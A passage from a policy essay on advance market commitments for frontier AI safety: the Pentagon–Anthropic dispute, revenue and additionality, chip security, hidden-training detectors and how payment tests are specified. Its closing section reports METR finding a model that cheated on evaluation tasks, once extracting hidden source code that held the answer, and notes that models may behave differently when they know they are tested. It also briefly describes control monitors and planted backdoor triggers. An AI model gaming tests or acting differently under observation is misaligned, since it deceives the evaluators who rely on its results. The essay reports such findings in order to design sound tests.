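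Some labs paid more attention to political bias at about this time, and OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of it in the autumn of 2025. It is hard to tell how much the order contributed, because the labs also had a commercial reason to do this, since people of all political views use their products. If the order did contribute, it could also affect the models that customers well beyond the government use, because it is expensive to train a separate model for each customer's view of neutrality.

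The order shows that a government can attach a condition on how a model behaves to its purchases without paying extra for it. It also shows the drawback of choosing a property that is hard to define. Officials who can't say exactly what a neutral answer is have to accept documents about the model instead. A lab can supply those documents whether or not its model's answers improve.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

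In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Defense Department to put terms permitting "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic was willing to support most military work, but it would not drop its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

Anthropic refused to give way by the department's deadline at the end of February. The president then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label intended mainly for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. The designation threatened Anthropic's business with Pentagon contractors as well as the $200 million agreement, because those contractors had to consider whether they could still use its models in their work for the Pentagon.

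Anthropic sued, and the early rulings were mixed. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's instruction and one designation. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Neither ruling was final, but together they allowed other agencies to keep using Anthropic's products while the Pentagon could exclude the company from its contracts.

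OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's deadline. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. It planned to enforce these limits partly by running the models only in the cloud, under its own safeguards. Anthropic had refused the government's terms, and neither company had to change the product it sold to the public.

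This was an attempt to remove a restriction that the developer regarded as a safeguard. A government can use its purchasing power for any of its aims, and its military, economic and safety aims may conflict. An AMC for a safety property would need protection from other parts of the same government. Otherwise, one department might subsidize a lab for a safeguard while another punishes the lab for keeping it.

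The dispute also resembles hold-up, although it concerned how the customer could use the product rather than its price. Anthropic had already adapted its models for national security work when the department demanded broader terms. A contract for a safety property could reduce this risk by fixing the permitted uses along with the price. It would help less against a designation that the government imposes outside the contract.

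### Safety reviews as a condition of sale

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in 2026 that the government require safety reviews before it awards federal contracts to AI companies. This would serve the same purpose as an AMC for safety but through ordinary purchases. A lab that passed would become eligible to sell to the government but would receive no bonus.

Such a rule would cost the government little, and it could work well where a lab badly wants federal business and the review asks for something affordable. It would work less well for an expensive safeguard, because a lab would compare the cost with what it expected to gain from government sales. Anthropic has shown that a company may give up those sales over a condition it strongly dislikes.

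The scope of the review would matter as much as its difficulty. If it covered only the version that an agency buys, a lab could prepare a safer model for the government and leave the public one unchanged. Reviewing every model the lab releases would cover models that many more people use, but the lab would then have to bear the cost across its whole business to keep its government sales, which are a small part of it. The government might then have to add a payment or make the safeguard compulsory for all labs.

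## Deciding whether frontier AI lacks a buyer

Before promising any money, a government should work out whether more demand would change what a frontier lab does. Unlike pneumococcal vaccines, which had many users who could pay almost nothing, frontier AI has many customers who pay a lot, so a government would start as a minor customer.

### Public money and private demand

Anthropic reported run-rate revenue of about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Run-rate revenue is revenue from a short recent period scaled up to a year, so a growing company's run rate is higher than its past year's sales.

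OpenAI's revenue is harder to establish. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put its annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion in late September. But its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, equivalent to $40 billion a year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Both figures come from unnamed sources. Rapid growth during the quarter could explain some of the gap, since Mills' sources said sales to businesses had more than doubled since July. The two figures may also count different things. OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue differently, so comparisons between them are rough.

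The table compares a commitment of $1 billion a year with these figures. The last row uses the 2026 spending plans that *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collected from four large technology firms.

| Yardstick | Amount a year | $1 billion as a share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's run rate, end of October | $81 billion | 1.2% |
| OpenAI's recurring revenue, late September | Nearly $70 billion | 1.4% |
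| OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, times four | $40 billion | 2.5% |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion | 0.14% |

These firms are mostly building data centres because they expect customers to use them. But capital spending doesn't measure demand directly, and some of it pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

The vaccine pilot's fund equalled three years of poor countries' vaccine purchases. At its October rate of $1 billion every four and a half days, Anthropic's revenue over three years would be more than $240 billion.

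Governments currently buy little from the labs. In March 2026 Anthropic expected more than $500 million in recurring public-sector revenue that year, according to court filings described in Business Standard's *Anthropic says Pentagon blacklisting could hit sales, harm reputation* (2026). That was a little under 3 per cent of its run rate at the time and is well under 1 per cent of its October run rate. The company was suing over the loss of government business, so it had no reason to understate this revenue.

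The American government could steer early computer chipmakers by buying from them because it was nearly their only customer. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Apollo space and Minuteman missile programmes used more than 95 per cent of the chips made in 1965. Those purchases gave manufacturers the volume they needed to improve their production, and by the end of the decade they could sell to a much larger commercial market.

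Private demand for AI could still fall. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of fund managers in a November 2026 Bank of America survey expected at least one of the largest cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months. Customers seemed more confident. None of the 180 technology executives at large American companies whom PYMNTS surveyed earlier that year intended to cut their AI budget. If the fund managers are right, a binding government order, though still small, would be worth more to a lab than it is now, because the lab would still owe money for computing power that fewer customers wanted.

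### How innovation responds to market size

Most of the evidence that demand increases innovation comes from medicine. Finding more new drugs in large markets doesn't prove that market size led to the drugs, because a good new drug may have made the market large. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using the ageing of the American population. As the baby boomers reached middle age, the potential market for the drugs that middle-aged people take grew without any drug company causing it.

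Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1 per cent increase in the potential market for a category of drugs led to 4 to 6 per cent more new drugs in that category, including generic copies. In a version of their paper dated January 2004, they put the increase at about 5 per cent for new drugs other than generics.

If that figure held for AI, adding 1.2 per cent to Anthropic's revenue would produce about 6 per cent more new products. But a response this large is surprising even for drugs. If a market grows by 1 per cent and the number of new drugs in it grows by 5 per cent, the average new drug earns about 4 per cent less, and firms would eventually have less reason to develop one.

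Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, used newer data and methods and got a much smaller estimate. In their preferred calculation, a 1 per cent larger expected market led to only 0.23 per cent more new drugs. They estimated that it takes about $2.5 billion of extra revenue to bring about one additional drug. By their estimate, the same $1 billion commitment would increase Anthropic's new products by about 0.3 per cent. A government's forecast would therefore differ by a factor of about 20 depending on which estimate it used.

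Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied something closer to an AMC. American policies meant to increase the use of existing vaccines, such as the 1991 recommendation that all infants be vaccinated against hepatitis B, also made future vaccines against the same diseases more profitable. She compared those diseases with others that the policies didn't affect, and found that clinical trials of new vaccines against the affected diseases increased about 2.5-fold.

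Finkelstein's earlier working paper, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, estimated that each extra dollar of yearly revenue was associated with 5 to 6 cents of extra investment in developing the vaccine. Firms ran more clinical trials, but she could not detect any increase in pre-clinical trials or patent applications, which come earlier and better reflect attempts to find something fundamentally new. Firms were apparently moving vaccines they already had towards the market.

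Finkelstein judged the extra work small but socially wasteful for several diseases. In one case, however, the new technology brought greater benefits than getting more people to take the old vaccine.

*Market Size and Research* (Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, 2021) examines whether market size affects an earlier stage, biomedical research. It uses the introduction of Medicare Part D, which gave older Americans prescription drug insurance and so enlarged the market for some drugs much more than for others. It finds no causal effect over the following decade.

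A bigger market can increase clinical trials even when the buyer pays less for each dose. China has negotiated large price cuts on innovative drugs in exchange for covering them under national insurance. *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared trials of new drugs with trials of vaccines, which the policy did not affect, and found that the policy added 0.56 trials per disease per year. A government buying AI might offer a lab more sales instead of a high price, though this would be less effective with a lab that already has more orders than it can fill.

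These studies agree with what evaluators found in the vaccine pilot, where the AMC got factories built but had little visible effect on research. They suggest that an AMC for AI would work best for a safety technique already shown to work in the laboratory. A technique not yet invented would probably need push funding as well.

### Chips, power and researchers

A drug company that expects more revenue can usually hire another contractor and run another trial, but a frontier lab that wants to do more has to compete with its rivals for chips, electricity and experienced researchers.

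Google says it cannot meet demand for its data centres, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Microsoft cut its expected spending for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, as Fitzgerald reports. In its share prospectus, Anthropic lists its dependence on chips made in Taiwan as a significant weakness and warns that access to electricity could suffer too, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

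A lab also has to book much of its computing power years before it knows how much its customers will use, as The Indian Express's *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. A new government order could therefore do little to change how much computing power the company has next year.

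Anthropic isn't short of cash either. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to the prospectus figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. OpenAI depends more on its investors. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so $1 billion would cover roughly eight days of losses.

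A lab with no spare computing power can serve a new customer only by taking capacity from something else. An AMC could therefore change what the lab works on without increasing the total amount of work. That may be enough, since the government aims to steer the lab rather than enlarge it. The drug studies may be a reasonable guide here, because Acemoglu and Linn compared categories of drugs, so their estimate includes firms that switched between them. But the government would need to know what the lab gives up. If the lab takes researchers off one safeguard to build the subsidised one, the public may gain very little.

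AI products also overlap more than drugs do. A heart drug and an antibiotic are separate products with separate markets, while a lab sells one general-purpose model to programmers, banks and hospitals. The lab will develop most abilities for the customers who pay the most, and its other customers will get them too.

A small commitment is easy to overlook in a fast-growing market. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to The Straits Times. At that pace, it grew by 1.2 per cent, the share that $1 billion represents, in about three days.

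### What a commitment adds

Additionality is the extent to which a payment causes something that would not have happened without it. Suppose a government promises to pay F if a lab meets a target by a certain date. Let p₀ be the probability that the lab meets the target without the promise and p₁ the probability with it. On average the government pays p₁F, and the promise adds p₁ − p₀ successes, so

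cost of each additional success = p₁F / (p₁ − p₀).

If a government promises a lab $1 billion for meeting a target, and the promise raises the lab's chance of success from 90 to 95 per cent, each additional success costs $19 billion. If the promise raises the chance from 10 to 40 per cent, each additional success costs about $1.3 billion. An AMC looks safe in both cases because the government pays nothing if the lab fails, but in the first case it is mostly paying for success it would have got for free.

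These probabilities are only guesses, and the lab can guess better than the government. The government can still learn something about p₀ before it commits, but how it can do so depends on who already wants the product.

#### Capabilities the market already rewards

Coding is the clearest example of a frontier AI capability that already has buyers. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in sales in 2026 partly because of its popular coding tool, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by PYMNTS. By September, Anthropic had more than 1,900 customers that had each spent at least $1 million over the previous year. A lab that builds a better coding tool can expect to earn far more from such customers than from any likely government premium.

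The market rewards lower prices as well. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for high-volume work such as processing invoices, at half the price of two other models in its range. A government that had promised a bonus for cheaper invoice processing would probably have paid it for this model. The bonus could also have given the labs another reason to race each other.

To test additionality, the government could ask independent forecasters when the capability will arrive without the commitment and how much sooner it would arrive with it. It should do this before announcing anything. It could also look at the labs' published plans and at whether private customers are already paying for earlier versions. If most forecasters expect several labs to reach the target before the payments would begin, the government should not make the commitment, since it can wait and buy the product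 at the market price.

Some narrow coding tasks may be an exception. A government might run old software in a programming language that few companies still use, so labs have little reason to train models on it. The government should assess the market for such tasks separately from the much larger market for AI coding.

#### Capabilities with few paying customers

Some useful tools have many potential users who can't pay much. A small water company needs help finding weaknesses in its software, but it can't spend what a bank spends on security. Cuéllar and colleagues describe a "healthcare aide" that could help nurses and physician assistants in places with too few doctors. Scientists who study diseases of poor countries have a similar problem.

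This is the closest match to the original case for vaccine AMCs. But a general-purpose model may learn to do the neglected task without anyone asking for it, whereas developing a vaccine for rich countries doesn't produce one for a neglected disease as a by-product.

The government can test for this fairly cheaply by giving some of the intended users, such as clinics, free access to the best existing models for a few months. If the models do the job well, the product already exists and the users only lack money, so an ordinary subsidy would be simpler than an AMC. If the models do it badly, the government should find out why. A model may lack training data in the local language, which a company could collect if it had a reason to. But if the clinics have no reliable internet connection or no time to learn the tool, a better model won't help, and the government would be paying for something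 that people don't use.

The government should also ask companies what they considered building but dropped. If a firm stopped funding a prototype for lack of customers, that is good evidence of a missing buyer, provided the firm can show records from before the government expressed an interest.

The companies that respond may not be frontier labs. A commitment of $1 billion a year is about 1 per cent of a large lab's revenue but many times that of most start-ups. Start-ups would probably build the healthcare aide on top of a model they rent from a lab. That could be an excellent use of public money, but it would do little to steer the lab.

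#### Safety properties that protect other people

If somebody steals a powerful AI model and uses it to attack hospitals, most of the victims won't be the lab's customers. The lab therefore has too little reason to protect the model, much as a factory has too little reason to limit its pollution. Similar reasoning applies to safeguards that stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, and to hardware that lets outsiders check what a chip is doing.

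AI companies already have some reason to invest in safety, even if too little. Anthropic says in its prospectus that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and financial results. The company delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to the Indian Express, and no government paid it to do so.

Suppose that a safeguard costs a lab $50 million a year, cuts the lab's own expected losses by $30 million, and saves everyone else $500 million. The lab would lose $20 million by building it, so it won't do so unless someone pays it slightly more than that. But if the safeguard saved the lab $60 million, the lab would build it without a payment. The benefit to everyone else is the same in both cases, so a large public benefit doesn't prove that a payment will change what the lab does.

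To tell these cases apart, the government needs to know what each lab already does, what the law requires and what it would cost to go further. If a lab built a weak version of a safeguard, then estimated the cost of a stronger one and rejected it, it has shown roughly how far it will go in its own interest. It also helps to know whether large customers ask for the safeguard in their contracts. If they do, labs may provide it without public money.

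The government should set this baseline as of a date before anyone knew about the AMC. Otherwise, a lab that was about to introduce a safeguard at its own expense could hold it back and collect the payment. The public would then get the safeguard later and pay for it, which is worse than if the government had never made the offer.

Additionality is probably highest for safeguards that put a lab at a disadvantage to its rivals, because no lab is likely to provide them alone. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own, but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does. A payment for a safeguard that hurts a lab's competitive position would also have to make up for the business the lab expected to lose, which could be far more than $1 billion.

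### Whether a small government order could matter more than its size

Revenue may be a poor measure of a government's value to a lab, as the $1 chatbot deals suggest. A government purchase can reassure banks, hospitals and other governments about a product. It also puts the lab in contact with officials who may later write rules for AI, and it sets a precedent for other buyers.

Anthropic made a version of this argument in court after the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. According to the filings, more than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts, and one financial technology firm cut a contract from $10 million to $5 million because of the dispute. Talks with financial institutions over contracts worth about $180 million were also disrupted. Executives said the government's actions could cost billions of dollars in 2026, several times the company's expected public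 sector revenue. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic again warned investors in its prospectus that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation.

The later figures don't show damage on that scale. Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $19 billion in early March (Small, 2026, *Anthropic Doubles Revenue to Nearly $20B in a Few Months*), passed $30 billion in April (Asianet Newsable, 2026, *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*), and had reached $81 billion by the end of October. It might have grown even faster without the dispute. The early court rulings also limited the harm, and in August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was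 'illegal and baseless'*).

The case also involves a punishment, and a reward may not have an equally strong effect in the other direction. Although a blacklisting can make contractors drop a product, a government premium doesn't oblige anyone else to buy it.

A better argument for a small commitment is that it only has to change a decision about one team. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and had earned about $6.6 million per employee over the previous year. At that rate, $1 billion equals the annual revenue from about 150 employees. At the October run rate, the number is closer to 65 if headcount stayed the same. A project to build a single safeguard might need fewer people than that. The calculation leaves out the project's computing power, but it also overstates the cost of moving people, because a company would not lose the average revenue per employee each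 time it reassigned a researcher.

A payment that is trivial to an AI company could be large for a team competing with others inside the company for staff and chips. The team's manager could point to a guaranteed customer, which most safety teams lack. But this works only if the company's leaders let a team's revenue affect how many staff and chips it gets. If chips are scarce and the leaders believe their next model will decide whether the company survives, they may give the chips to that model regardless of what the government offers.

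Nobody has tested whether an advance market commitment changes what a frontier lab works on. A government could list safety properties that are about equally difficult and randomly choose some to receive a modest but binding commitment. Before the draw, volunteer labs would report the staff and computing power they had assigned to each property, and an auditor would check the figures again a year later. If resources for the chosen properties grew while those for the others stayed about the same, small commitments would be worth expanding. If the other properties lost as much as the chosen ones gained, the money would only have moved safety work around. With so few labs and properties, the test could detect only a large effect, but a smaller one wouldn't justify the cost.

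## Describing the purchase so that it can be tested

A lab's managers won't assign researchers to a subsidised safeguard unless they know in advance what would earn the money. The vaccine pilot's sponsors could explain this fairly easily, because a clinical trial shows whether a vaccine works. Most AI safety properties have no agreed equivalent, so the target profile has to define the test as well as the product.

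### What a target profile contains

Take a device that tells inspectors when somebody secretly trains a model on chips that are supposed only to run finished ones. Its profile would settle five points:

1. The function: the device raises an alarm when training starts and stays silent during permitted work.
2. The minimum threshold: it catches, say, 99 per cent of attempts and rarely gives a false alarm.
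3. The test: how many attempts the tester makes, how the tester disguises them, and how often a supplier may try again after failing.
4. The tester: who runs the test, who pays for it, and whether the supplier can block the results.
5. The conditions after payment: how long the supplier must maintain the device, and what it owes if somebody finds a way round it.

The test has to be large enough for the threshold. A device that catches a fraction d of attempts will catch all of n independent attempts with probability dⁿ. To have less than a 5 per cent chance of paying for a device that falls short of d, the tester needs

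n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln d.

For a threshold of 99 per cent, that means 299 attempts without a miss, and for 99.9 per cent it means 2,995. But a test this strict also rejects good products. A device that catches 99.5 per cent of attempts would fail the 299-attempt test more than three times out of four. If the test instead allows up to 20 misses in 3,000 attempts, the same device passes about nine times in ten, while one that catches only 99 per cent passes less than 4 per cent of the time.

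The contract should also limit retries, because a worthless product with a 5 per cent chance of passing on each try has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once in 20 tries.

The sponsor has to describe the device in terms that can be tested, because a promise to pay for any device it finds satisfactory would bring back the hold-up problem.

The table ranks some AI purchases from the easiest to specify to the hardest.

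| Purchase | What a tester could measure | What the test would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip location checks | Distance from a trusted server | What the chip is doing |
| Devices that detect hidden training | Share of attempts caught, and false alarms | Training on chips without the device |
| Tamper-evident chips | Whether hired attackers leave traces | Attackers with more money or time |
| Formally verified software | Whether a proof is valid | Mistakes in what the proof is about |
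| Protection of model weights | Whether hired attackers can steal a dummy file | Insiders and unknown methods |
| Interpretability tools | Whether a tool finds a behaviour the tester planted | Behaviour that nobody planted |
| Alignment | Nothing that researchers agree on | Possibly the most important failures |

### Secure chips

In *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, applied part of the AMC idea to AI chips. It proposed that every high-end AI chip carry a security module. The module would check that the chip had approved, up-to-date software and, where required, a valid operating licence, and would disable the chip if it did not. Existing chips already had some of the parts, and CNAS estimated that leading firms could complete the module in 18 months to four years.

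To get firms to do the research, CNAS recommended "advance export market commitments". The Commerce Department would promise better access to foreign markets for chips with specified security features. For instance, it might agree to approve more sales to lower-risk customers in China, or not to extend export controls to new countries. As in an AMC, the government would make its promise in advance, but it would not buy the product. The firms would earn their reward from ordinary customers, without public money.

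The CNAS proposal is also a useful guide to writing a profile. A requirement that a chip "resist tampering" means little unless the contract describes the attacker. CNAS distinguished users who barely try to get around the controls from those who try secretly and those who try openly. A tamper-evident chip, on which any interference leaves permanent traces, may be enough if inspectors can visit, but otherwise the chip has to withstand the attack. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still listed protection against state-level attackers as an open problem. To find out what is realistic, a sponsor could first run the public prize that CNAS suggested for finding weaknesses in the security features of today's chips.

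Congress has since moved towards a legal requirement instead. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, aims to stop smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. By December 2026 the bill was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

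The bill asks for much less than CNAS did. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would let a company comply through regular on-site audits, certificates from an American firm that controls the chips, or electronic location checks. CNAS's operating licence would have been a way to disable a chip. *The Chip Security Act*, the CAIS Action Fund's defence of the bill, quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires such a "kill switch".

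To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The message and reply must both cover the distance, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may have caused the delay. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds that firms could run these checks cheaply with software alone, and Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated them on Nvidia's H100 chips.

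In March 2026, however, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment. In December it announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips. A sponsor that sets its threshold by asking firms what is possible has a similar problem, and would learn more by asking for a demonstration, because firms that hope for a subsidy also gain from making the work sound difficult.

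The details of inspection also matter. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out that the House committee's version of the act allows "periodic" audits. If smugglers know when inspectors are coming, they can move incriminating chips beforehand. A purchase contract could easily contain the same mistake.

Location checks are a poor target for an AMC because Nvidia is already adopting them and Congress may soon pass a bill requiring something similar. The tamper-evident module is a better target, since the bill doesn't require it. But CNAS's reward has become harder to offer. Another bill in the defence package would block sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months, so the Commerce Department may not be able to promise access to that market.

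### Devices that detect hidden training

If governments agree to limit the training of new models, each will want to check that the others' data centres only run existing ones. Delaney's *AI safety prizes* (July 2026) names compute verification, which includes such checks, as the most promising subject for AI safety prizes. People already know what would help and can describe it in technical detail. One of Delaney's suggestions is an AMC for a set number of devices that would convert existing data centres so that they can run models but not train them.

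Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a possible component. Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of electric current. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to the current drawn when the chip was idle or processing users' requests, and used it to flag anything different. Although the model was given no examples of training, it detected all 188 fully recorded bursts of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

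A profile needs figures like these, but they also show that the method is far from a finished product. If every chip in a data centre with 100,000 chips gave false alarms at that rate, inspectors would face about 11,000 an hour. The rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single alarm. The model Kimpson trained was tiny by current standards, and no operator adjusted the disguises to defeat the detector.

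The device also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recording that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then failed to detect any instances of one kind of disguised training. It still raised no alarms during permitted work, so an inspector would have noticed nothing wrong. A profile therefore has to specify who makes the recording and how, as well as how the device performs.

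Other designs collect different evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world and record a fingerprint of the traffic. Someone would then have to rerun the computation elsewhere to see whether it matched the fingerprint. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a way to reduce the work of such checks by sampling at random from records that the operator has committed to in advance. By the formula above, if the operator has falsified 1 per cent of the records, a sample of 299 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one falsified record.

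A chip could also run a model inside a secure enclave, a protected area that certifies which model produced an answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no such service from the main AI providers but estimated that these companies could comply with a requirement to offer one within two to three years.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* gives three thresholds that a sponsor could put into a contract almost unchanged. Its author would be confident that verification substantially slowed training if inspectors could do any one of the following:

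- account for more than 95 per cent of the chips' computation
- wipe the chips' memory every few minutes
- recheck outputs so thoroughly that the capacity for smuggling out hidden data fell below 0.01 per cent

The author knew of no prototype that reached any of these figures. They also assume current training methods, so a contract lasting several years would need a way to update them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort to build and install the hardware, which would make the target neither technologically close nor distant.

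Deciding whether this is the right function to buy is harder. According to the same system overview, knowing how a data centre divides its computing between training and running models is probably not enough, because that figure is too coarse. Running a model can also be part of developing the next one, since developers often train models on answers that other models have produced. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a check on monitored chips can't rule out training in a secret data centre. Governments could use an AMC to buy a device that works on the chips it is attached to, but they would still have to find the other chips.

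### Software, model weights and interpretability

Formally verified software comes with a computer-checkable mathematical proof that it meets a written specification. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, as Delaney notes, so the sponsor can verify success without knowing how to achieve it. Writing the specification is the difficult part. A company might prove that its software never sends a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, over an unencrypted connection, but an employee could still carry the weights out on a disk. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove something about a computation without revealing its data, have a similar weakness, since programmers' mistakes in writing the conditions have allowed people to prove false statements.

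Protecting the weights is harder to test because the desired result is that nothing happens. A lab that reports no thefts may have good security, or it may have failed to notice a theft. The sponsor could instead hire attackers, give them six months and a budget of $5 million, and pay the lab if they fail to steal a dummy file. That is a clear test, but a foreign intelligence service could spend far more and might already have someone working at the lab. Or the sponsor could ask independent forecasters how much a security measure reduces the risk of theft. This covers more kinds of attack, but the supplier would have to invest for years without knowing what the forecasters will conclude.

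Interpretability researchers try to work out what is happening inside a model. For some problems, testers know the answer because they planted it. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for example, ran a $50,000 contest to find the hidden trigger in a model they had altered to misbehave. A government could plant a hundred different triggers and pay for tools that found at least 90 with few false reports. A tool that passed might still miss a dangerous tendency that arose during normal training, since nobody would have designed that tendency to be findable. Delaney also warns that interpretability changes quickly, so a prize for a particular technique could be irrelevant within a year.

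Delaney places AI control somewhere between hardware and alignment. Control means limiting the harm a model can do even if it has bad aims. A contest could ask for a weak model that supervises a stronger one and reliably flags its malicious actions within a fixed computing budget. This would be easy to score, but the sponsor would have to build the malicious model first, and a real one might behave differently.

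### Alignment and the choice of targets

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution in enough detail for a technical prize. A varied panel of safety researchers could instead award a prize of perhaps billions of dollars once they agreed with high certainty that somebody had solved the problem. Delaney prefers smaller rewards along the way, because progress will probably come in many steps. A firm would also find it hard to raise money for a product whose only customer is a panel that may never agree.

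Rethink Priorities reached a similar conclusion in 2022, after one of its researchers spent about 16 hours investigating a large alignment prize. The main obstacle was finding a question worth the money. Entrants would need to know what a winning answer required, and a criterion like "these five researchers think it will work" would be too vague. The researcher recommended waiting until nearly all alignment researchers accepted the question and a sceptic had tried to find flaws in it.

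Another proposal from 2026 would pay experts to define the outcomes before anyone offers a large reward. It would start with a few million dollars and a public contest for ideas. Coefficient and GiveWell, which both direct charitable spending, had run similar contests for about $100,000 each and received 150 and 49 good submissions respectively. Safety researchers would then put a value on each outcome, perhaps by dividing an imaginary budget among the outcomes, while lawyers, economists and forecasters worked out which ones a contract could be based on.

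One reader objected that many alignment problems have no reliable measure of success. The reader added that AI systems may already be able to work on the few that do by trial and error, which would make a prize unnecessary. The proposal's author replied that AI systems are probably worst at problems where people can state the final result exactly but don't know how to reach it, such as producing formally verified software. This is a fair answer for now, but AI systems could become good at these problems during a contract that lasts several years.

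Spending a few million dollars on design is easy to justify when a bad specification could waste billions. But the experts who assign values to outcomes may favour their own fields, and agreeing on what an outcome is worth doesn't show how to test whether it has been achieved. The sponsor should therefore ask a separate team to draft a test for each outcome and then try to pass it without achieving the outcome. If the team succeeds, the sponsor should fix the test or drop that outcome from the commitment.

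In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *AI safety prizes*, Austin, who was particularly keen on AMCs, thought supporters of prizes underestimate how much work it takes to find entrants, make it easy to take part and give fast feedback. Austin also thought the size of the reward mattered less than people assume, since a book review contest had found better writing than some essay prizes with large rewards. Chris Leong replied that money can help to create prestige. The size of the reward probably matters more for an AMC than for an essay prize, because a company has to recover its development and production costs.

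### How payment tests go wrong

The evaluation organisation METR (2026) showed how much money could depend on a single scoring rule. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

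Suppose a government had promised $100 million for a model with a time horizon of 24 hours. The table shows what it would have owed under three ways of treating the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval | Payment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Nothing |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | $100 million |
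| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | $100 million |

If the contract didn't mention cheating, each side could defend its own reading of the result. A sliding scale wouldn't settle the dispute, because at $10 million for each hour, the bill would be $113 million, $710 million or more than $2.7 billion, depending on how cheating was treated.

A contract could adopt METR's standard method, but the interval for that method includes 24 hours, so the tester couldn't conclude with confidence that the model fell short. If the government required the lower end of the interval to exceed 24 hours, it would owe nothing under either of the first two methods. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, and the right contract would have let the tester declare the test inconclusive.

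A rule against cheating also works only if the tester detects the cheating. METR noted that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The model also showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well during the test and differently afterwards, whether or not its developer intended this.

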